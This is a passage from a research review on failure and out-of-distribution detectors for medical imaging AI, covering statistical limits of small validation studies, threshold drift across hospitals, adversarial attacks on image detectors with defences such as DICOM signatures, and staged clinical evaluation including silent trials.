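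A surface measure suits the liver because the organ is large. An outline that misses 3% of the liver's volume but is otherwise perfect still has a Dice coefficient of 98.5%, even if the missing part is the tip of a lobe that a surgeon plans to keep.

| Detector | Internal AUROC | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | External AUROC | External sensitivity | External specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
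| Softmax confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Ensembling | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

On the external scans, the energy score usually ranked failed outlines as more ordinary than good ones, and it caught none of the five failures. Softmax confidence had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.60 here, compared with 0.96 in Woodland and colleagues' earlier test on 27 liver MRI scans. The disagreement scores did much better, in line with Zenk and colleagues' benchmark. They also need little extra computation for this model, because it already runs five networks on every scan.

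### What 18 out of 18 proves

Pairwise Surface DSC caught all 18 failures. Bennett and colleagues give its sensitivity a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 in both tests, which reads as if there were no uncertainty. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the observed scans and recalculates the sensitivity each time. Because the observed scans contain no missed failures, every resample gives a sensitivity of 100%, as it would with only two failures.

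An exact calculation asks how low the true sensitivity could be without making the result surprising. If the detector catches each failure independently with probability p, it catches all n with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower limit:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Test | Failures caught | Exact lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 13 of 13 | 79% |
| External | 5 of 5 | 55% |
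| Both | 18 of 18 | 85% |

A detector that misses one failure in ten would still catch 18 in a row 15% of the time, and five in a row 59% of the time. So the study gives good evidence that the detector finds most of this model's failures, but for scans from outside hospitals, it cannot rule out that the detector misses four in ten failures.

The comparison with ordinary Pairwise Dice also rests on only 18 scans. Pairwise Dice caught 16 of them, two fewer than the surface version, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The main evidence that the surface version is better is that it raised fewer false alarms on the internal scans.

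Bennett and colleagues labelled failures differently in the threshold-setting and test stages, which probably made the test easier. One radiologist alone labelled the 400 scans used to set the thresholds and called 52 of the outlines failures (13%). The same radiologist would have failed 10% of the internal test outlines and 12% of the external ones, but the test labels were decided by majority vote, which reduced these to 3% and 5%. At least two readers had to agree on each remaining failure, so these are likely to be the worst outlines.

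The results fit this explanation. Bennett and colleagues set each threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. Detectors normally do worse on new data than on the data used to tune them, but Pairwise Surface DSC did better, with a J of 0.88 on the internal test and a best J of 0.64 on the threshold-setting scans. If the false alarm rate had been 12% in both cases, a J of 0.64 would mean a sensitivity of 76%. A hospital that applied the stricter radiologist's standard should therefore expect some misses.

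Most of the detector's flags were wrong even in this favourable test, because failures were rare in both the internal and external scans. On the internal scans, it flagged all 13 failures and about 46 good outlines, so 22% of its flags were right. On the external scans, it flagged the five failures and about 22 good outlines, so 19% were right.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the outlines would otherwise be checked. Someone who checked only the flagged outlines would have looked at 59 of the 400 internal scans and found every agreed failure. For a research group preparing thousands of outlines, that would mean much less checking. Staff who already check each outline before using it would mostly use the flags to decide where to look more carefully.

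### Why the scores change in a hospital

Even this study left out many difficult inputs. The database search returned 17,911 scans from 919 patients. Bennett and colleagues kept those whose description named the liver, then removed partial, non-diagnostic and wrongly oriented ones, which left 1,890. Many of the excluded scans would never have gone to the model, but a hospital that relied on automatic routing would sometimes send it a partial or mislabelled scan, and the study did not test how the detector would handle these.

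Benchmarks also distort the ratio of OOD to valid images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the average OOD dataset was 24 times as large as the valid test set for tumour cells, 59 times as large for surgical instruments and 3 times as large for brain MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues note that valid images are more common than OOD images in clinical use, so the share of flags that are correct would be far too high if measured on these sets. The valid sets are also too small to measure low false alarm rates accurately. A rate of 1%, for example, would produce only about two false alarms in the 181 valid brain scans.

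A threshold chosen at one hospital can also fail at another, even when the detector ranks scans just as well. All six detectors in the liver study raised more false alarms on the external scans, although the increase was tiny for Pairwise Dice. The false alarm rate of Pairwise Surface DSC rose from 12% to 23%, even though its AUROC improved from 0.97 to 1.00.

The threshold was at fault. Five failures and 95 good outlines make 475 pairs of one failure and one good outline, and an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 means that the detector ranked at most two of those pairs in the wrong order. Some other threshold would therefore have caught all five failures with at most two false alarms, whereas the Houston threshold produced about 22. The external scans came from 31 scanner models, compared with nine in the threshold-setting group, and typically had thinner slices (2 mm against 3 mm). The five networks'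 outputs may have differed slightly more on such scans even when the result was good.

A change in the source of the images can also cause missed cases, which are more dangerous than false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a classifier that looks for disease in images of the digestive tract. On images from a different source, its specificity was still 87%, but its sensitivity was only 42%, so it missed more than half of the disease. A failure detector with a fixed threshold can miss failures in the same way if a new scanner lowers all its scores. Staff would notice a rise in false alarms within days, but they might mistake a drop in flags for an improvement.

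The endoscopy study recommends choosing the threshold on data from the hospital that will use the model, so that sensitivity stays above a set minimum, and passing the remaining cases to a person. When the model kept only the 25% of cases where its confidence was highest, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 65% to 80%, but people had to handle the other 75%.

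Conformal recalibration on acceptable local scans would correct the false alarm rate. On the external liver scans, a threshold that flagged four of the 95 good outlines would still have caught all five failures, but this is known only in hindsight. Checking a new threshold for misses requires failures, which are scarce when the model is good. At the external rate of 5%, an expert would have to review about 100 outlines to find five. Bennett and colleagues add that updating the clinical model may change how well the old threshold works, in which case the hospital has to search for failures again.

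## Testing the detector against deliberate tampering

The detectors in the liver study and the benchmarks failed on scans that no one had designed to fool them. Someone who wants a wrong answer can search for an image that gets past the detector, and an error rate measured on ordinary scans does not show how often that search would succeed.

### Who could alter a scan, and why

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. Four kinds of attacker are plausible for a clinical model.

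| Who | What they can reach | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that bills for treatment | Images it takes itself | Payment for a condition the patient does not have |
| A patient or claimant | Photographs and records they submit | An insurance payout or a clean bill of health |
| A hospital employee | The image archive or routing software | Hiding an error, or harming the employer |
| An outside intruder | A compromised archive or network | Extortion or sabotage |

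Finlayson and colleagues raised an early concern about fraud in a 2019 *Science* article on attacks against medical AI, pointing to the money at stake in billing. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises their experiments on a classifier for diabetic eye disease. The attacks often succeeded, with or without access to the network's internals, and people could not see the changes to the images.

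The image archive is the point most exposed to intruders. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) report that more than 90% of healthcare institutions use digital image archives, and that many of these archives lack modern security features. They also cite breaches that exposed nearly 50 million American patient records in 2022. Exposed records have not necessarily been altered, but an intruder who can copy files may also be able to change them.

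Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker who has its weights can calculate which changes will work, but an attack may also succeed without them. Dietrich and McShannon (2026) make this assumption in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, where they design two attacks that do not use the model's internals. One adds noise around the edge of the nodule.

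### Slipping past the detector or flooding it

An attacker may want the system to accept an input that should go to a person. The input could be an image of something outside the model's scope, or an ordinary scan altered so that the model gives the wrong diagnosis. In both cases, the attack succeeds only if the detector does not flag the input.

An attacker may instead try to make the detector flag good scans until the service stalls. If tampering raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 60% at a clinic that takes 200 acceptable photographs a day, staff would have 120 to review instead of ten. At five minutes each, that would take ten hours. If the clinic switched the detector off to clear the queue, it would also lose the detector's protection against the first kind of attack.

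A detector can resist attacks that alter valid images but fail against attacks that alter unfamiliar ones. Stoica and colleagues tested both on everyday photographs, letting each pixel change by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. An existing detector, PRO-GEN, had an AUROC of 56% against the first attack and 11% against the second. Their own smoothing method, with its best base detector, had an AUROC of about 59% against both. However, the attacks in that comparison targeted the score before smoothing, so an attacker who allowed for the smoothing might do better.

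### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Most attacks in these studies use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the network's output. The tester alters the image slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the total change to each pixel within a set limit. The result depends heavily on which output the tester chooses to attack.

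In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three signals from a finished classifier into one detector. When attacks targeted only the classifier, the detector had a higher average AUROC on all four networks than the 15 detectors they compared it with. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, with a limit of 4 grey levels, and varied the weight the attack gave to evading the detector. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary photographs.

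| Network | Weight 0 (classifier only) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 26.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 24.7 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 31.0 |

A developer who attacked only the Swin-T classifier would report that 16% of attacks succeed, when the true figure is at least 99%. Attacking both the classifier and the detector can also understate the risk if the two goals are badly weighted. At a weight of 2, the attack probably prioritizes fooling the detector so heavily that it often fails to change the diagnosis, and the system again looks fairly safe. Testers therefore have to try a range of weights and report the worst result. Gursoy and Mansard do this and conclude that their detector is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

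The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector flagged every photograph altered by an attacker who ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account evaded it with no trade-off.

### When a flat score hides a weakness

A gradient search stalls where the gradient is zero. This can happen in ReLU networks because a unit with a negative input still outputs zero when that input changes slightly. Suppose an image's confidence depends on a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.5), where x is a pixel value of 0.3. The gradient is zero at that value, so the attack doesn't change the pixel and the tester records the detector as robust. But if the test allows a change of 0.3, the pixel could reach 0.6, and confidence would start to rise once the pixel passed 0.5.

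Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked GOOD and the detectors they compared it with. They explain that it is worse for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, because an accurate classifier is unlikely to be completely flat around the images it was built for. On their handwritten-digit models, most unfamiliar images lay in flat regions. The attack's usual random starting points made the problem worse, because a large random change often moved the image into a flat region.

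Bitterwolf and colleagues addressed this by starting their searches from several places: near the original image, from a higher-contrast version of it, and from the most successful altered images found in attacks on the other models (transferred attacks). For each image, they kept the highest confidence that any attack had found. One detector, CEDA, looked much more robust when the transferred attacks were left out. Outlier Exposure did not show this effect, although its training objective was very similar. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of their figures may still be too favourable, so they argue for a certificate.

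Attacks designed for one detector can also work against others. Gursoy and Mansard made images to defeat their own detector, and five standard detectors accepted at least 99% of those images at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary photographs.

A detector that samples parts of an image at random can also mislead a tester, because each gradient is noisy. A credible attack therefore averages over many random draws. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes such a test on photographs of industrial products. On one dataset, the AUROC fell from 97.7% to 78.2% under a simple one-step attack, 76.2% under a standard repeated attack and 67.1% under an attack adapted to the detector. On another dataset, the adapted attack was slightly weaker than the standard one.

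No single attack is always the strongest, so the worst result across attacks matters for each input. Suppose one attack defeats the detector on 30 of 100 images and another on 25, with ten images in common. The separate success rates are 30% and 25%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 45% of the images.

### What attacks do to medical detectors

Medical classifiers are easy to fool. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments in which changes of about one grey level cut classifiers' accuracy to about 6% on MRI scans and about 25% on mammograms and CT scans. One explanation, cited in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, is that medical images are highly standardised and their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap.

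Altered medical images may also be easier to spot. *LatAtk* cites Ma and colleagues, who found that the changes spread well beyond the lesion, which makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker can adapt to this as well, and *LatAtk* presents an attack that concentrates its changes on the lesion.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska built a tampering detector that adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether the diagnosis changes. Noise tends to disrupt a carefully calculated alteration more than it disrupts a genuine image. They tested the detector on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and fundus photographs, with three networks and four attacks limited mostly to changes of 0.01 or less. On average it detected 94.8% of altered images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

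Each attack in this test stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which made it easier to detect. Stopping there leaves the image close to the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a little noise can easily push it back. An attack that continued further might produce an image whose diagnosis noise does not change. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack resistant to noise would be hard to create, but they don't report trying, and averaging over random draws of the noise is a standard way to do it.

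They also left out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. This is defensible because a failed attack does no direct harm, but it affects the reported detection rate. For one chest X-ray model, the average detection rate was 99.1% on successful attacks and 86.1% on all 624 test images, which also include images the model had misread before any attack.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *RODEO*. They attacked the detectors' own scores from ten random starting points, altering both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 2 grey levels. Each detector learned one class of image as familiar and had to flag the rest. The table gives AUROCs as percentages before and after the attack.

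| Images | PatchCore | Transformaly | PrincipaLS | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 98.5 → 1.3 | 78.1 → 5.8 | 68.9 → 26.8 | 87.3 → 68.6 |
| Brain MRI | 91.4 → 0.0 | 98.3 → 4.5 | 70.2 → 32.9 | 76.3 → 68.4 |
| Tumour detection | 92.8 → 9.2 | 97.4 → 6.4 | 73.5 → 24.4 | 89.0 → 67.0 |
| COVID-19 | 77.7 → 3.8 | 91.0 → 9.1 | 54.2 → 15.1 | 79.6 → 58.3 |

An AUROC near zero means that the detector rated almost every unfamiliar scan as more ordinary than almost every valid one. An attacker with a single goal would alter only one kind of image, so AUROC would probably fall less. Even so, the detectors with the best results on unaltered images offer very little protection against tampering.

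RODEO trains on attacked images, including artificial unfamiliar ones that an image generator makes by modifying familiar scans. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced these artificial images with everyday photographs, the AUROC on attacked head CT scans was only 1.3%. But resistance to attacks comes with weaker detection on untouched images. On clean brain MRI, RODEO scored 76.3% and Transformaly 98.3%, and a hospital using RODEO would have this weaker detection even if its scans were never attacked.

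RODEO did worse in a later comparison. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, attacked nine detectors on ADNI, an Alzheimer's disease research dataset, with changes limited to 4 grey levels. RODEO's AUROC fell from 75.5% to 24.6%. Their own detector, AROS, is trained so that the effect of a small change dies away inside the network. Its AUROC fell from 80.9% to 61.7%. The data and the limit both differed from those in the *RODEO* paper, so the cause of RODEO's weaker result is unclear. A manufacturer's claim of robustness means little unless it includes the limit used in testing.

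Earlier medical studies often did not test attacks on the detector. In *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Uwimana and Senanayake (2021) tested a Mahalanobis detector on microscope images of blood cells, some infected with malaria. Its AUROC was above 99% for three standard attacks and 84% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's answer. None of the four attacks targeted the detector. The reported AUROCs are also identical to two decimal places for two different networks, probably because of a copying error.

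### How much priority tampering deserves

People disagree about whether hospitals should spend much effort testing for deliberate tampering. One argument against it is that the evidence comes from researchers attacking research images, which shows what is possible but not how often it happens. A new scanner, in contrast, can affect every patient scanned on it.

Attackers also have easier options. An intruder who controls an archive can delete scans or lock staff out without knowing anything about neural networks. A dishonest clinic can submit a real scan of a sicker patient, which no detector would flag as unusual.

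Tampering alarms are also hard to use because attacks are rare. If one scan in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with the average performance that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report would raise about 320 flags for each attack it caught.

The need for testing depends partly on how much is automated. If a radiologist reads every scan, an attacker gains little from a change that affects only the software. When the model's output alone clears a patient or approves a payment, the same change is worth money, and the attacker can repeat it with every claim. It may also work at every hospital that uses the product.

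Supporters of worst-case tests add that these tests also reveal weaknesses to accidental defects. Mirzaei and Mathis provide some evidence, since they also tested their nine detectors on everyday photographs with defects such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, four detectors kept an AUROC above 15% under attack. Ordinary defects lowered the AUROC of these four by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 13 to 28 for the other five. However, three of the four had started with a lower AUROC and ended up no better than the other five, so only AROS was clearly ahead. An attack test can therefore suggest how sensitive a detector is to ordinary defects, but it cannot replace testing on images from the hospital's own scanners.

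Most hospitals should test the detector against natural shift before testing it against attacks. Skipping the attack test is hard to justify when a system issues results or approves payments without a person looking at the image, or when it accepts images from outside the hospital. The test requires computing time and existing images, but no patients. A poor result doesn't have to rule the product out, because the hospital can block many attacks by other means.

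### Controls outside the detector

A digital signature protects an image against changes of any size. The scanner computes a short fingerprint from the pixel values and the patient's details, then signs it with a secret key. Before the model runs, the hospital's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. Altering one pixel by one grey level changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports such signatures.

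Signatures do not help if someone steals the key or alters the image before the scanner signs it. Legitimate processing, such as compressing a file or removing a name, also breaks the signature. The processing software then has to sign the new version, and each additional machine that can sign must also be protected.

Access logs record which account opened, replaced or exported a file. They help staff find the scans that need a second reading, but do not prevent tampering. They are useful for this only if someone who can edit the archive cannot also edit the log. A log of requests to the model can reveal a long run of nearly identical images, which may mean somebody is searching for one the detector will accept.

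| Event | OOD detector | Signature check | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes made in the archive | Unreliable | Fails, as it should | Shows the account used |
| Realistic tumour added in the archive | May miss it | Fails, as it should | Shows the account used |
| Clinic scans a sicker patient under a false name | Misses it | Passes | Little help |
| Chest X-ray sent to an eye model | Usually flags it | Passes | May show the routing error |
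| Disease absent from training | Sometimes flags it | Passes | No help |

The false-name case needs a different check, such as comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones or auditing the clinic's claims. To withstand a flood of false alarms, a hospital needs enough staff to read the deferred scans and a rule about who may switch the detector off. Signatures also help staff find the cause of a sudden rise in flags. If the signatures on the flagged scans are valid, the most likely cause is a new scanner or setting. If many fail, the hospital should look for tampering or for a processing step that did not sign its output.

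## Clinical studies needed before and during first use

Benchmarks and attack tests use images that researchers already have. To learn how a detector performs in a particular hospital, researchers have to study that hospital's scans and staff, in stages that put patients at risk only when earlier results justify it. The criteria below are suggestions, and each hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

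| Stage | Question | Data | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective tests at outside hospitals | Does the detector catch the model's failures on scans from elsewhere? | Stored scans from several hospitals, with expert labels | It meets the targets for sensitivity and false alarms at every hospital | It does no better than a simple confidence threshold, or defers more cases than staff can review |
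| Silent trial | Do the results hold on live cases here? | Every input the model receives, with its output hidden from those giving care | The lower limit on sensitivity meets the target at a fixed threshold | Misses cluster in one patient group or one kind of failure |
| Supervised use on a small scale | Do clinicians respond well to flags? | A few trained users, with an independent check of every case | Users resolve nearly all correct flags, in the time available | A missed failure harms a patient, or users dismiss flags unread |
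| Comparative trial | Is care better than without the detector? | Patients, clinicians or hospitals in randomly assigned groups | Fewer errors reach patients, and harm stays within a preset margin | An independent committee finds more harm in the detector group |
| Continued monitoring | Does the system still work? | Scores, flags and a random sample of unflagged cases | Results stay within the limits (use continues) | Results leave the limits and nobody can explain why |

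### Retrospective tests on scans and records

To test a detector on patient records, researchers first need groups of patients it should flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) explains how a hospital can build such groups from its own data. Developers always exclude some patients from a model's training data, and those patients can serve as OOD cases. Some are excluded for a fixed reason, such as age, and others for one that can change, such as a treatment. To imitate a new disease, researchers can withhold everyone with a particular diagnosis and retrain the detector.

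Zadorozhny and colleagues tested six out-of-distribution detectors using records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam. The clinical task was to predict whether a patient about to leave the unit would die or return within seven days, so they trained the detectors on records from patients' last day there. A patient on a ventilator is not about to leave and should not get a prediction, but no feature recorded ventilation directly, so the detectors had to infer it from other measurements. The best detector, a normalising flow, had a near-perfect AUROC for patients who were still four or five days from discharge and an AUROC above 0.90 for patients with COVID-19.

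The guidelines also include checks that an AUROC leaves out. Clinicians should look at the patients with the highest scores, and at the features that contributed most to those scores, to see whether the reasons make medical sense. Researchers should look separately at the scores of patients with rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned, and a detector might flag such patients just because it has seen few of them, even though the model is meant to find them.

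These tests cover only the groups that somebody thought of, and the example comes from one hospital. Zadorozhny and colleagues list other hospitals and corrupted values as further tests. The COVID-19 result is hard to interpret because the AUROC was also above 0.90 for patients who were only suspected of having the disease, and both groups came from a separate pandemic database. The detector may have responded partly to differences in how or when staff collected the data. The tests also do not show whether the clinical model was wrong about the flagged patients.

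A retrospective test should compare the detector with a simpler rule that defers the same number of cases. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* evaluated a rule for intensive care that combined the model's confidence with scores for the quality of its explanation and its agreement with guidelines. Within each model, at least 99.4% of the rule's decisions matched those from deferring the least confident cases. The study also tested a confidence threshold that guaranteed a limit on the error rate. The threshold could accept 86% to 97% of predictions about death with an error rate of at most 10%. For predictions of a long stay, it accepted only 15% on average, even with a permitted error rate of 20%. A hospital that had to review the other 85% would gain little from the model.

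### How many failures a study needs

What a study can prove about sensitivity depends on how many model failures it contains. By the calculation used for the liver CT study, a study with no misses among n failures shows a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence, once 0.95ⁿ is 5% or less:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

The study therefore needs 59 failures, or 299 for a sensitivity of 99%. The failure rate across the 500 test scans in the liver CT study was 3.6%. At that rate, a study would need about 1,640 scans on average to collect 59 failures and about 8,300 to collect 299. A study of 1,640 scans has nearly an even chance of containing fewer than 59. Planning for about 1,900 scans raises the chance of reaching 59 to roughly 90%.

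A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. The table shows the numbers for a 95% sensitivity target when the plan allows one or two misses.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed | Scans at a 3.6% failure rate | Chance that a detector with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,640 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 2,580 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 3,440 | 87% |

Researchers have to choose the row in advance. If they plan for 59 failures, see one miss and then extend the study to 93, the detector has had two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

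This calculation covers only the average sensitivity across all patients. To show the same sensitivity in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a hospital would need about 16,400 scans, assuming the same failure rate. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because most scans are acceptable. A study of 1,640 scans, of which 1,581 were acceptable, would estimate a 12% false alarm rate to within about 1.6 percentage points.

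### Choosing and labelling the cases

Researchers can shorten a study by enriching the sample with scans on which the model is likely to fail. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, stresses the prevalence effect, which is the base-rate problem again. Researchers have to recalculate the share of flags that are correct, using the model's failure rate at the hospital.

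The spectrum effect is harder to correct because it changes the sensitivity itself. Suppose a detector catches all gross failures and 85% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 91% in a hospital where 60% of failures are subtle, but 98.5% in an enriched sample where only 10% are subtle. An enriched sample is useful for finding weaknesses and testing rare groups, but the main estimate should come from consecutive cases.

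Errors in the labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a study has 59 failures and 1,581 acceptable scans, and the readers wrongly label 1% of the acceptable scans as failures. That adds 16 false failures. A perfect detector would flag none of these 16, so its measured sensitivity would be 59 out of 75, or 79%. At least two readers should therefore judge each case without knowing whether the detector flagged it, and a third should settle disagreements. The study should also report results by the strictest reader's standard, because a majority vote tends to keep only the most obvious failures.

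Verification bias arises when the detector's own flags determine which cases get a proper check. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, reviewers who read only the 1,240 flagged scans would find 270 failures, all of them flagged, so sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Finding the 30 missed failures requires reading unflagged scans. A random tenth of the 8,760 unflagged scans would contain about three failures, each standing for ten, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90%. But with only three failures in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. Reading a larger share of the scans that scored just below the threshold would probably find more of the misses, but the analysis would then need to give each of those scans less weight.

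Breast screening shows how large this bias can be. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain. Its sensitivity was 91% for the 876 cancers that doctors found at that screening. Doctors diagnosed another 1,125 cancers within 39 months, and the AI had flagged only a quarter of those women. Counting all the cancers, its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The 54% figure may understate the AI's sensitivity, because some of the later cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, but the 91% figure leaves out most of the cancers that the doctors also missed.

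### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the care team does not see its output, so it does not affect treatment. The trial can reveal problems that tests on stored scans miss, such as misrouted files, missing values and new equipment. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in how hospitals adopt AI. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI after deployment, silent trials vary widely in their terms and reporting, and no formal guidance exists.

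Kelly and colleagues followed their retrospective study with a silent trial of 9,266 cases at 12 screening sites in London. They had set the AI's threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both studies, but the threshold no longer suited the images. With a new threshold, the AI recalled 6.7% and 10.0%. Only the 5,588 cases read after the change can be used to test the new threshold, because the earlier cases were used to choose it.

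In the retrospective study, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine, compared with 6.3% on the older one, but few of the images came from the newer machine.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, came closer to testing a detector. They ran a chest X-ray system for two months at a Vietnamese hospital without affecting care. The system's first network rejects side views and images of other body parts, which sometimes arrive with the wrong label. They did not measure this network's errors at the hospital, but they say this should be done because a change of setting may affect the network too.

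They did measure the network that looks for abnormalities, on 6,285 examinations. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, fell from 0.831 in the laboratory to 0.653 at the hospital. Part of the fall comes from the mix of patients, since 28% of the hospital's X-rays were abnormal, compared with 48% of the training data. With the hospital's sensitivity of 68.6% and specificity of 83.9%, the F1 score would have been 0.74 if 48% of its X-rays had been abnormal. So if the laboratory test set had the same mix as the training data, about half of the fall reflects worse performance. Many of the missed cases had broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images.

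Some of the most detailed figures on deferral concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that labels unfamiliar records "indeterminate" and gives them no risk score. On stored records with over six million predictions, it rejected about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Patients get repeated predictions, so one rejection seldom matters. In the typical group of patients tested, the detector rejected every prediction in the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of those who developed it.

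Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, then tested a related rule on live records from 754 emergency visits. If COMPOSER's score fell in an uncertain middle range, a language model searched the patient's notes for other explanations before the system raised an alarm. Sensitivity stayed at 70.8%, and the share of correct alarms rose from 25% to 58%. The rule applies to borderline scores, though, not to unfamiliar patients. Two clinicians also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. That suggests the alarms were more useful than the figures indicate, but reviewing only false alarms cannot reveal missed cases.

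None of these live studies measured how many unfamiliar inputs a detector caught. A trial to measure this would store the score, the flag and the hidden output for every input, including those that the routing software should have stopped. Experts would then label all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. Rare inputs may not turn up during the trial, so researchers can add some. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires stress tests before a system leaves the silent stage, using images such as scans with severe metal artefacts or unfamiliar anatomy. Results on added cases belong in a separate table because nobody knows how common such cases are.

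### Supervised use and the DECIDE-AI guideline

In supervised use, a few clinicians see the flags and act on them, while a colleague checks every case independently. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what studies at this stage should report. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts and has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones.

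Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full checklist. Several items bear directly on a detector:

| What the study should report | What that means for a detector |
|---|---|
| How the system handles missing or low-quality data | The scoring method, the threshold and what happens after a deferral |
| How users were chosen and trained | Whether they knew what a flag means, and what it does not cover |
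| Agreement between users and the system | Every flag that a clinician overrode, with the reason |
| Errors, their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects | Missed failures as well as false alarms |
| Changes made during the study | Each new threshold, with its date and the results before and after |
| Usability and learning curves | Whether responses to flags improve or become careless with experience |

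Vasey and colleagues make a comparison group optional at this stage, because small studies can rarely show a difference in effectiveness. They also accept changes to the system during the study if researchers make them safely and report them. They left out users' trust in the system because there is no accepted way to measure it. This gap matters for a detector, because a flag works only if the clinician takes it seriously. They add that following the guideline doesn't show that a study was well designed.

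Reporting on these points has been poor. Across 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues found that authors reported 30% of the AI-specific items on average, compared with 85% of the general ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because ten of the studies were published by the month the guideline came out. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given consent, so in some studies there may have been no clinicians using the AI, and therefore no clinician behaviour to report.

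### What clinicians do after a flag

If a detector flags 95% of the model's failures and clinicians resolve 80% of those flags correctly, 24% of the failures remain uncorrected. A silent trial can measure how many failures the detector flags, but not how often clinicians resolve the flags correctly, because clinicians do not see them.

A good detector can be of little use if its message is unclear. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how staff should treat an "indeterminate" patient differently from one with a low risk score. A busy nurse may well treat them the same. The team suggests splitting the label by cause so that, for example, a record with many missing values leads to a request for more blood tests.

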